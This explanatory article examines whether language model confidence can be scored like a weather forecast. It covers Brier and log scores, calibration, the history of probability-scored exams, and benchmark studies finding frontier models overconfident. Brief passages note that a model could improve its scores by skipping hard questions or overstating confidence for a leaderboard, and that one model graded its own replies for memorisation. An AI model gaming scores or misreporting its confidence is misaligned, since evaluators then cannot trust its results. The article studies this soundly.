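# Can language model answers be scored as probabilistic forecasts?

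## What makes an answer a forecast

A probabilistic forecast, such as "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow", assigns a probability to an event whose outcome the forecaster does not know. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a formula for scoring such forecasts once the outcome was known, and statisticians have since developed a general theory of which scoring formulas are suitable.

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Such a model can attach a probability to its answer, and researchers often check those probabilities with the formulas meteorologists use to score forecasts. It is not obvious that these formulas apply, because the fact in question may have been on record for centuries, and because the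 model produces both the answer and the probability that it is right.

### One answer at 80%

Suppose a user asks which chemical element has atomic number 74, and the model replies "tungsten" with 80% confidence. To score the 80%, a grader has to know which event it refers to. The natural reading is that the event is "tungsten is the correct answer", which leaves 20% for all other elements combined. The grader also needs a way to find out whether the event occurred, such as an answer key, which pairs each question with its correct answer. Tungsten is also called wolfram, so if the key lists only one name, the grader will mark the other wrong unless there is a rule for matching answers that mean the same thing.

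A forecast is a probability attached to a defined outcome that the forecaster does not control. "I'll finish this book tonight, 80%" is partly a promise, since the speaker can stay up late to make it true. A language model can't change the answer key, but it does choose which answer is scored, and this causes problems when training rewards the answer and the confidence together. The resolution is the procedure that determines whether the outcome occurred. It can rely on an answer key, a later event, a software test, or a person or program that grades the work.

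Write q for the probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event occurred and y = 0 if it did not. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared gap between them:

Brier score = (q − y)²

Lower is better. If the key lists tungsten, the model's 80% earns (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the key had listed some other element, it would have earned 0.64. A forecast of 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "right" and "wrong", and so comes out at twice these values. Anyone comparing figures from different papers should check which version each paper uses.)

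The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(q) if the event occurred, ln(1 − q) if it did not

A higher logarithmic score is better, and the best possible score is zero. The tungsten answer scores ln(0.8) = −0.22 if right and ln(0.2) = −1.61 if wrong. A forecaster who gives probability zero to an outcome that happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast afterward.

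Squares and logarithms look arbitrary until one asks what a forecaster would do to get a good score. Suppose the event has a true chance p and the forecaster, who knows this, reports q. The expected Brier score weighs the two possible results by their chances:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term on the right. That term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting p. A rule with this feature, under which reporting one's actual probability gives the best expected score, is a proper scoring rule. (Where honesty is the only best report, as it is here, statisticians call the rule strictly proper.) The log score is proper as well. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, the expected scores are:

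| Reported probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

An honest forecast still has an expected Brier score of 0.21 here, because the event is uncertain to the forecaster. The Brier score penalises overstating and understating by 0.2 equally, whereas the log score penalises the overstatement more, and its penalty for false certainty has no limit. Both rules are proper, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a confident mistake does.

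A scoring rule can easily look fair without being proper. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, give the example of a vocabulary question that asks which of puppy, snail, scratch, grindstone and duck is closest in meaning to "whelp". An examinee might believe that puppy has a 0.60 probability of being right and duck 0.40. If the score is the probability placed on the right answer, reporting these beliefs honestly has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while putting everything on puppy has an expected score of 0.60. The examinee therefore gains by hiding the doubt, and a grader who reads the responses will think the examinee was certain.

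### Calibration, and why it isn't enough

A single score is weak evidence, because someone who gives 80% to a wrong answer may be a poor judge or may have met one of the two cases in ten that the 80% allowed for. Telling these apart takes many answers. Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the answers given 70% are right. Leclercq, Jans and colleagues (2000) asked Belgian students to attach a confidence to each exam answer. They explain in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* that if a student marks ten answers at 60%, the teacher should expect six of them to be right.

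The usual summary figure for language models is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Take 100 answers, half at 0.9 and half at 0.6. If 40 of the first fifty are right and 30 of the second fifty, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.05.

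This figure needs a lot of data. A perfectly calibrated student who marks ten answers at 60% will get exactly six right only about a quarter of the time, and luck alone produces an average gap of 12 percentage points between confidence and success. With a thousand answers, that average gap falls to about 1.2 points. Because the formula takes absolute values, gaps in opposite directions do not cancel, and small groups of answers make students look worse calibrated than they are. Leclercq and colleagues report a mean "realism" of 79 for 3,801 first-year students on a 45-question vocabulary test, where 100 is a perfect match between confidence and success, so the average gap was 21 points. But 45 answers spread over six permitted confidence levels average fewer than eight per level, so a fair part of those 21 points is probably noise.

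A low calibration error, even a well-measured one, doesn't show that the answers are better than guesses. Compare two models that are each right on half of their answers. Model A attaches 0.5 to every answer. Model B attaches 0.9 to half of its answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.1 to the other half, of which 10% are right. Both have an expected calibration error of zero, but Model B has the better Brier score, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 against 0.25. On a true-or-false quiz, a coin toss with "50%" printed after each answer would do as well as Model A. Model B's probabilities separate the answers that are mostly right from those that are mostly wrong, so a user can keep the ones marked 0.9 and look up the rest.

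The difference shows up when one splits the average Brier score into parts. If all the answers in a group carry the same confidence, then

average Brier score = calibration error − separation + a(1 − a)

Here a is the overall accuracy. The calibration error in this formula is the average *squared* gap between confidence and accuracy, and the separation is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Both models have a = 0.5, which contributes 0.25, and zero calibration error. Model A's separation is zero and Model B's is 0.4² = 0.16, so 0.25 − 0.16 gives Model B's score of 0.09.

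The last term can mislead. Consider a third model that is right 95% of the time and attaches 0.95 to every answer. Its Brier score of 0.0475 beats Model B's because it is accurate, but its confidence is as useless as Model A's for telling one answer from another. Leclercq and colleagues list a version of this confusion among the reasons educational research on confidence marking stalled between 1960 and 1980. Researchers treated the new test score as a single measurement, when it combined how much students knew with how well they judged their own knowledge. For a language model, the remedy is to publish the accuracy next to the Brier score, and to compare that score with what the same model would have earned by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer.

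### Probabilities for things already settled

It can seem confused to give a probability of 80% to the claim that tungsten has 74 protons, because that fact is already settled, unlike whether it will rain tomorrow.

An answer that is already fixed can still be given a probability if the probability describes the uncertainty of the person answering. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, a RAND Corporation report on military training, make this point about exam questions. Whoever holds the key knows which answer it designates as correct, but the student may be very unsure. The probabilities, they write, "characterize the student--not the item question and answers." Two students can hold different probabilities for the same question, and so can one student on different days. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985)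 held this view of all probability, including probabilities about the weather. The statistician Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, summarises him as saying that probability is a feature of a person's description of the world, not of the world itself. De Finetti still did not think every number was equally good, because a description should take full account of what the person knows.

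Even an answer to a mathematical question, where the truth is already fixed, can be scored as a forecast, because the Brier score needs only a probability and an outcome. For example, someone who has checked only that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 8,051 might say there is a 40% chance that it is prime. That is a sensible figure, because about four in ten of the numbers near 8,000 that pass those three checks are prime. The laws of probability give every mathematical truth probability one, so only someone who has not finished the arithmetic can hold the 40%, but the forecast can still be scored. Since 8,051 is 83 × 97, it is not prime, and the forecast's Brier score is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16.

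The primality of 8,051 can't be re-run, but the answerer's situation can be repeated. One can collect a few hundred numbers to which the same person gave a 40% chance of being prime and count the primes among them. The count depends on who picked the numbers. A quiz writer who chooses composites that look prime, such as 8,051, can make the same person's 40% answers look badly overconfident. A calibration figure therefore describes an answerer on a particular set of questions, and it may not carry over to another set.

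Shuford and Brown also list the sources of a student's uncertainty. The most important is a lack of facts and reasons, but the student may also misread the wording or be unfamiliar with the standards and values of whoever wrote the question. This last source matters because, if the key decides the outcome, the honest probability to report is the probability that the answer matches the key. That is lower than the probability that the answer is true whenever the answerer suspects the key is wrong or idiosyncratic.

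### Exams answered in probabilities

People scored answers to settled questions as forecasts well before language models existed. *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1966) describes several researchers who arrived at the idea independently in the early 1960s, including Masanao Toda in Japan and de Finetti in Europe. In 1965 de Finetti published a long article on how to distinguish levels of partial knowledge about a test item. *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (2004) quotes him as saying, "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible." His methods included full probabilities and a simpler scheme in which students only rank the options. For third graders, who could hardly write down probabilities, he once suggested giving each child five gold stars to distribute among the answers.

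The complaint behind this work was that ordinary marking discards information about a student's confidence. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. Massengill and Shuford show that a student's best strategy is then to answer every question with the most likely option, even if its probability is low. A student who is certain of an answer and one who only slightly favors it therefore mark the same option. Plain accuracy on a language model benchmark scores answers the same way and loses the same information. Giving some credit for a blank helps a little, because a blank then shows that the student's confidence fell below some threshold, though not how far below.

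In a 1966 paper, Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill gave a general account of what they called admissible probability measurement procedures. These are scoring systems under which students maximise their expected score if and only if they honestly report their degrees of belief, whatever their level of knowledge. Such systems are strictly proper scoring rules. For items with two possible answers, they derived the condition that a system must meet and a method for generating any number of them. Poizner and colleagues describe their log-based version as one of the most practical. It gives one point plus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, and truncates the curve at the bottom so that nobody can lose an infinite amount. A small drawback is that the truncated rule no longer distinguishes among very low probabilities.

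In *Cybernetic Testing*, a talk from May 1965, Shuford (1967) describes the method running on an Air Force computer. A student sits at a screen with a light pen. The screen shows four answers, each with a line whose length represents its probability and a number for the score she will get if that answer is correct. She points at a sign to raise one probability, and the computer lowers the others to keep the total fixed. On the first question, she puts all the probability on "Mean Value Theorem" and scores 1.0. On the second, she rules out Abraham Lincoln and John Adams, gives most of the probability to Warren Harding and a little to Benjamin Harrison, and scores 0.96 because the answer is Harding.

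Multiple choice is the easy case, because the test lists all the outcomes. The 1966 paper also covers items where the student must supply the answer, as a chatbot ordinarily does, and shows that a minor modification of an admissible scoring system is enough to handle them. Massengill and Shuford explain why in their companion report. A student who can think of no answer has to skip the item. A student who thinks of one answer faces a question with two options, that answer and "some other answer that I haven't thought of", and divides the confidence between them. With two candidate answers there are three options. A model that writes "tungsten, 80%" is answering the same kind of two-option question, with the remaining 20% on any other answer. A corollary, which contradicted accepted opinion at the time, is that fill-in-the-blank tests suffer from guessing just as multiple-choice tests do.

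Shuford reports that with college students, multiple-choice tests had a split-half reliability (the agreement between scores on two halves of the same test) of 0.6 to 0.7 under ordinary marking and about 0.9 under probability scoring. Poizner and colleagues ran a more careful test on 507 psychology students. They wrote questions on subjects that nobody would know, such as the construction of Kentucky rifles, and handed out fact sheets that let each student eliminate one, two, three or four of the five options. Because they had set the level of knowledge, they could calculate how reliable each marking method should be. Probability scoring and de Finetti's simpler ranking were both more reliable than right-or-wrong marking. These results show that students' probabilities carry more information about them than the answers they select. But reliability measures consistency, and a student can be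 consistently overconfident. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes decision analysis programs that still examine students this way.

The proof that any proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities assumes that the answerer wants the highest expected score. In the literature on exams, Shuford and Brown quote the statistician Leonard Savage on a student who competes with others for a single prize. That student wants the best chance of coming first, and can sometimes improve it by stating bolder probabilities than they believe. A pass mark can distort behaviour in a similar way, and so, presumably, can a public leaderboard if developers care only about the top place.

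### Where a model's probability comes from

Shuford and Brown remark that only the student can see the student's probabilities and that "there is no biological law" making the responses reflect them. They used the scoring rule to encourage students to report those probabilities. With a language model the difficulty is nearly the reverse, because at least three different numbers could be called its probability, and they may not agree.

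One possible forecast is the token probability. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice item, a researcher with access to these probabilities can read off those for the letters A to D. For a longer answer, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives 0.80 to "tung" and then 0.99 to "sten", it gives about 0.79 to "tungsten". The result is the probability of a particular wording, so a model may give modest probabilities to "tungsten" and "wolfram", which name the same element, while giving almost none to any other element.

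Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model writes out, such as "80%". Its great advantage is that it refers explicitly to correctness. But the model generates this text in the same way as the answer, so only experiments can show whether the stated probability tracks how often the model is right. Stated confidence should at least be a number. Leclercq and colleagues complain that early studies let students choose between labels such as "weakly sure" and "fairly sure", which nobody can compare with a success rate.

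A researcher can also put the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often each answer appears. If eight of ten replies are "tungsten", after grouping replies with the same meaning, the answer frequency is 0.8. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals or need the model to state a number. But ten samples can only give multiples of 0.1, the frequency changes with the amount of randomness, and it primarily measures how the model behaves. A model can give the same wrong answer every time. Shuford and Brown saw the same problem in measures of a student's uncertainty that ignore the answer key, because a student who is certain of a wrong answer scores the same as one who is certain of the right answer.

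A probability for a model's answer can come from, for example, its token probabilities or its stated confidence. Scoring does not require deciding which of these is the model's real belief. Each procedure gives a number q between 0 and 1 for each answer, which can be scored as (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The score applies to the model together with the procedure, so a model may be well calibrated by its token probabilities and badly calibrated by its stated confidence.

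### The conditions

An answer with a percentage attached can be scored as a forecast if five conditions hold. If any of them fails, the resulting number may still be useful for tasks such as flagging answers for a second look, but it should not be called a forecast score.

1. The outcome is defined before anyone looks. "The answer matches the key, counting wolfram as tungsten" will do. "The answer is good" won't, because two graders could disagree about it without either making a mistake.

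2. The resolution is independent of the answerer. A key that someone compiled from other sources meets this condition. Agreement among the model's own replies does not, because an error that runs through all of them would count as a success.

3. The probability comes from a stated procedure. Someone repeating the test needs to know which of the three numbers the researcher used, how the question was worded, how many samples went into a frequency, and what the researcher did with a reply that contained no number.

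4. The scoring rule rewards honesty, and this includes its treatment of blanks. If the average covers only the questions that the model chose to answer, a model can improve its Brier score by declining the hard ones, and a proper formula offers no protection against that.

5. There are enough comparable questions. A few hundred at similar levels of confidence will support a rough statement about calibration, provided that they are separate questions. Fifty rewordings of the one about atomic number 74 are closer to a single question, since a model that is wrong about tungsten is likely to be wrong fifty times.

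## Factual questions answered with a stated confidence

The simplest forecast a language model can make is a short answer followed by a percentage, which is the model's stated probability that the answer matches the answer key. Someone other than the model wrote the key, and the prompt shows how the researcher obtained the percentage. Most of the difficulty comes from choosing the questions, which can change a calibration result as much as switching models does.

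### SimpleQA

In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain how they got questions with one stable answer. Question writers had to specify the kind of answer they wanted. They couldn't ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so they had to ask for the city or the company. They had to name the season when asking about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*, because the answer changes during the series. Each writer also supplied a web page that supported the answer. OpenAI kept a question only if a second person, working independently, gave the same answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the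 questions are still faulty.

The questions also had to be hard. Question writers saw four replies to each one from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore an unrepresentative sample of what people ask, which matters for the calibration results.

To get a probability, the researchers asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They sorted the answers into 15 groups by stated confidence and plotted the accuracy of each group. For GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller versions of both, accuracy rose with stated confidence, so the percentages were somewhat informative. But accuracy was well below stated confidence, so the models consistently overstated their chances of being right. The larger model of each pair was better calibrated. OpenAI has since replaced all four models,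 though other researchers still use the prompt.

The prompt asks for a best guess on every question, so a model can't skip the hard ones. On the ordinary version of the test, where a model may decline to answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped 35% of the questions and GPT-4o skipped 1%.

Wei and colleagues also ran a second test, which ignored the written percentages. They asked each model every question 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as the probability that the answer was right. Accuracy again rose with this frequency in every model. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, even though its written percentages on the same questions were too high. The researchers grouped replies by exact wording, so "KVOS" and "KVOS-TV" would count as different answers. Splitting equivalent answers in this way can only lower the frequency of the most common one, and it may have hidden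 some overconfidence.

### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran a broader test of stated confidence and preregistered it, committing to a set of analyses beforehand. Five of their eleven models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six were ordinary chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

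On the multiple-choice sets, each model gave a probability for every option, and the researchers treated the highest as its confidence in its answer. On one set, HaluEval, the researchers showed the model a prepared answer instead of asking for one, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. About half of these answers were fabricated.

Across all the sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The table gives the averages for each set, calculated from the study's results for each of the eleven models.

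| Question set | Task | Questions compared | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school entrance test | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging a prepared answer | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
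| SciQ | Multiple-choice science trivia | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from the US college entrance test | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The models were overconfident on the harder sets and underconfident on the two easiest ones, which makes the headline figure hard to interpret. Weighting the rows by their number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, both lower than the published figures, but the gap is still nine points. With the same models and replies, a test with equal numbers of BoolQ and SAT-EN questions would have put average confidence within about one point of accuracy.

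A set can also be hard for one model and easy for another. On LSAT-AR, o3 was right on 97% of the questions and stated an average confidence of 82%, so it was underconfident. GPT-4o was right on 36% and stated an average of 86%, so the average gap of 25 points describes neither model. That row is also the weakest in the table, because the researchers compared only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the set from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 replies that hedged with phrases like "maybe", where one might expect a model to be least sure.

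For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, Michael and colleagues could compare stated confidence with token probability. Stated confidence was slightly better calibrated in most cases, and token probabilities tended to be higher. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this because the prompt asked for reasoning first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will give C a very high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound, so token probabilities can serve as forecasts only if they are measured before the model names an answer.

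### Life tables as the answer key

Trivia questions differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, where they could change the difficulty and keep everything else the same. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model estimates his age at death and states how certain it is that the estimate is within five years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the starting age, or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

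No particular man has to die for the researchers to score the reply. The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, the probability that the guess falls within the margin is

p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

where S_i is the chance that someone of that sex and starting age lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. The model's stated confidence should equal p.

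With a life table, the researcher can compute the term (q − p)² in the expected Brier score directly, without noise from individual deaths, which is rarely possible. However, this treats the table's probabilities as the true ones. The table applies death rates from 2022 to every future age, so a model whose forecast accounts for improvements in medicine could reasonably give a different probability for a 25-year-old.

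With a one-year margin, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The stated confidence rises as the task gets easier, but much less than the true probability does. The error at the one-year margin adds at least 0.06 to the average Brier score, since (0.342 − 0.096)² is about 0.06.

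| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average true probability of being within the margin | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

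Both groups guessed ages almost equally well. The best possible guesses would have had an average 56.8% chance of being right, because nobody can know when a stranger will die. The groups differed in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. The fifth row gives the slope from a regression of overconfidence on difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best achievable probability. A model that guessed well but always stated the same confidence would score 1. Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged 80%, scored 0.996, so its percentages barely changed with the margin. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05.

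Reasoning may not explain why the reasoning models did better, since they also tended to be larger and the prompt asked the chat models to write out their reasoning too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a slope of 0.19, close to the reasoning average. Some models may also have remembered the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the written reasoning, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3. In the replies with no such evidence, the models were still overconfident on hard questions. But those three models had only 35 to 45 such replies each, so a comparison limited to these replies depends mostly on the two Claude Sonnets, whose calibration errors were 0.037 and 0.071. GPT-4o's was not much higher, at 0.084. Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of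 the models being tested, and it found almost no memorisation in its own replies.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In the explanation Michael and colleagues favour, difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through the answerer's imperfect sense of how hard the question is. Confidence therefore varies less than accuracy, which leaves it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if people aren't vain. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: when two quantities are imperfectly related, extreme values of one tend to go with less extreme values of the other.

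In a made-up example, a model correctly answers 90% of 100 easy questions and 50% of 100 hard ones. It can only partly tell the two kinds apart, and it states 80% confidence when a question looks easy and 60% when it looks hard.

| | Look easy (80% stated) | Look hard (60% stated) | Average confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 easy questions | 75 | 25 | 75% | 90% |
| 100 hard questions | 25 | 75 | 65% | 50% |

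This model is perfectly calibrated on the whole test. Of the 100 questions marked 80%, it answers 90% of the 75 easy ones and 50% of the 25 hard ones correctly, for a total of 80. Of the 100 marked 60%, 25 are easy and 75 are hard, so the total is 60. But it is overconfident by 15 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 15 on the easy ones. If researchers drop the easy questions, they will report that the model is overconfident, even though its answers haven't changed.

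SimpleQA included only questions that at least one OpenAI model reply got wrong, which excluded easy questions. This filter probably caused some of the overconfidence that Wei and colleagues found, and measuring how much would require a comparison with unfiltered questions.

The innocent explanation doesn't apply to LifeEval. Each question states the margin, which is enough information to work out that a one-year target is harder to hit than a 20-year one. A forecaster who used that information well would show no hard-easy effect. Giving 34% to a target that has a 10% chance is a plain error, even if it comes from the same noisy link between difficulty and confidence.

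### When the question leaves the outcome uncertain

A model that knew the answer to every SimpleQA question could state 100% confidence each time and be perfectly calibrated. On questions of this kind, a model can become better calibrated just by learning more facts, without getting better at judging its own uncertainty. This is not true of LifeEval, or of the large experiment on US census data in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024).

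Researchers gave models ten facts about a real survey respondent, such as age and sex, and asked whether that person's income, which the survey records, was above or below $50,000. People who share all ten facts earn different amounts, so the best possible answer is often about 60%, and even complete knowledge of the population would not raise it to 100%. The event being forecast is also different, since it is "this person earns more than $50,000" rather than "my answer is right", as in the earlier cases.

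They obtained a probability in two ways. The first offered two options, A and B, and used the token probabilities of the two letters, averaged over both orders of the options. The second simply asked for the probability that the person's income was above $50,000. The test covered 160,000 people. Some of the results:

| Model | Calibration error, from letters | Brier score, from letters | Calibration error, written number | Brier score, written number |
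| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

About 37% of the people in the test earned more than $50,000, so a forecaster who wrote 37% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.23. GPT-4o mini's letter probabilities score slightly worse than that, while its written numbers score much better. The letter probabilities score poorly because they are far too extreme, although they rank people well. If one picks a high earner and a low earner at random, the letter probability is higher for the high earner 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the written number. A conventional statistical model that the researchers trained on 1.5 million other respondents had almost no calibration error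 and a Brier score of 0.13. Most of that 0.13 comes from uncertainty that the ten facts don't resolve.

A base model has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Cruz and colleagues found that the probabilities that base models assigned to answer letters clustered around 50%, while those of instruction-tuned models were often close to 0% or 100%. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points on average, and the tuned version was overconfident by 22. The tuned version of another model, Mixtral 8x7B, still gave widely spread probabilities when the researchers told it only a person's birthplace and race, which are weak predictors of income. This tendency can be hard to see on an ordinary quiz, because a model that gives extreme probabilities looks well calibrated wherever it is right.

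Most of the tuned models were better calibrated when they wrote out the probability, perhaps because they were then asked for a probability rather than a choice between two lettered answers. The best-calibrated model differed from one census task to another.

Calibration also depends on the mix of respondents. Scores from the tuned Mixtral 8x22B's letter probabilities were on average 17 points lower for Black respondents than for Asian respondents with the same true chance of a high income. Most models showed no such striking difference, but a single calibration figure for the whole population would not have revealed the ones that did.

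### Frontier models in 2026

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) report Brier scores for more recent models. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private so that no model could have trained on them, and asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each question three times. A quarter of the questions are meant to be unknowable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. They counted a refusal as a random guess at 25%, because leaving refusals out would have favoured the models that refuse most often on difficult questions.

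With four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting and 0.141 at the lowest. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. With only 200 questions, differences of about 0.01 are probably noise.

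One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. It would have scored 0.143 if it had given every answer a confidence of 82.7%, so varying its confidence between answers improved its score by 0.04. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by the same calculation, so varying confidence improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10. The model was right more often, but the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least on this test, where some kinds of question were much easier for the human than others.

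The "unknowable" questions were also easier to guess than their author intended. The best models stated 25% confidence in their answers but were right far more often. Presumably some colours are more likely than others for a kiosk in Madrid. A model that gives all four options equal probability because it can't know the answer ignores information that a good forecaster would use.

The most widely published figures on stated confidence come from Humanity's Last Exam. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected very hard academic questions from specialists, and the final version has 2,500 of them. The test asks for confidence in the way SimpleQA did. It reports a root-mean-square calibration error, for which *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical proofs that borrows the measure, writes out the formula:

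RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. Two equal groups with gaps of 0.1 and 0 have an expected calibration error of 0.05 and a root-mean-square error of about 0.07. The root mean square is never smaller than the average gap, so a model's average stated confidence is at most its accuracy plus its calibration error. The last column below applies this limit to the scores that Scale AI, which runs the test with the Center for AI Safety, had published by May 2026. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces those scores.

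| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79 | 87% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5% | 77 | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80 | 84% |

When the test came out in January 2025, models typically had calibration errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%. The errors have since fallen a lot, but the last column is about as high for the strong models as for the weak ones. This suggests that much of the improvement came from getting more answers right, and less from stating lower confidence, though the column gives only an upper limit and so can't prove it. Gemini's figures are what one would expect from a model that stated 97% confidence in every answer.

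Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard from the autumn of 2026 shows that the pattern doesn't always hold. One entry has an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but a calibration error of only 20, so its average confidence can't have been above 67%. The most accurate entry, at 54.8%, has a calibration error of 39. The leaderboard lists no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which has an accuracy of 46.1%.

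The selection problem is worse here than with SimpleQA, because a submitted question was accepted only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. A low calibration error would not be enough to recommend a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that has zero calibration error because it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an audit of question answering by models from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models stated 90% to 100% confidence, they were right far less often than that. In one part of the audit, they gave 167 wrong answers and had stated more than 80% confidence in 120 of them. That count alone doesn't show overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model could have an even larger share of its mistakes above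 80%. If it stated 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and 900 were right, all 100 of its mistakes would be above 80%.

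## The same question asked many times

On hard questions, the percentage a model writes after its answer is often far too high. Researchers can instead send the same question many times and use the frequency of each answer as its probability.

### From replies to a forecast

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times which element has atomic number 74. The prompt is identical each time, and the model has no record of its earlier replies. Four replies are "tungsten", two are "wolfram", three are "tantalum" and one is "rhenium".

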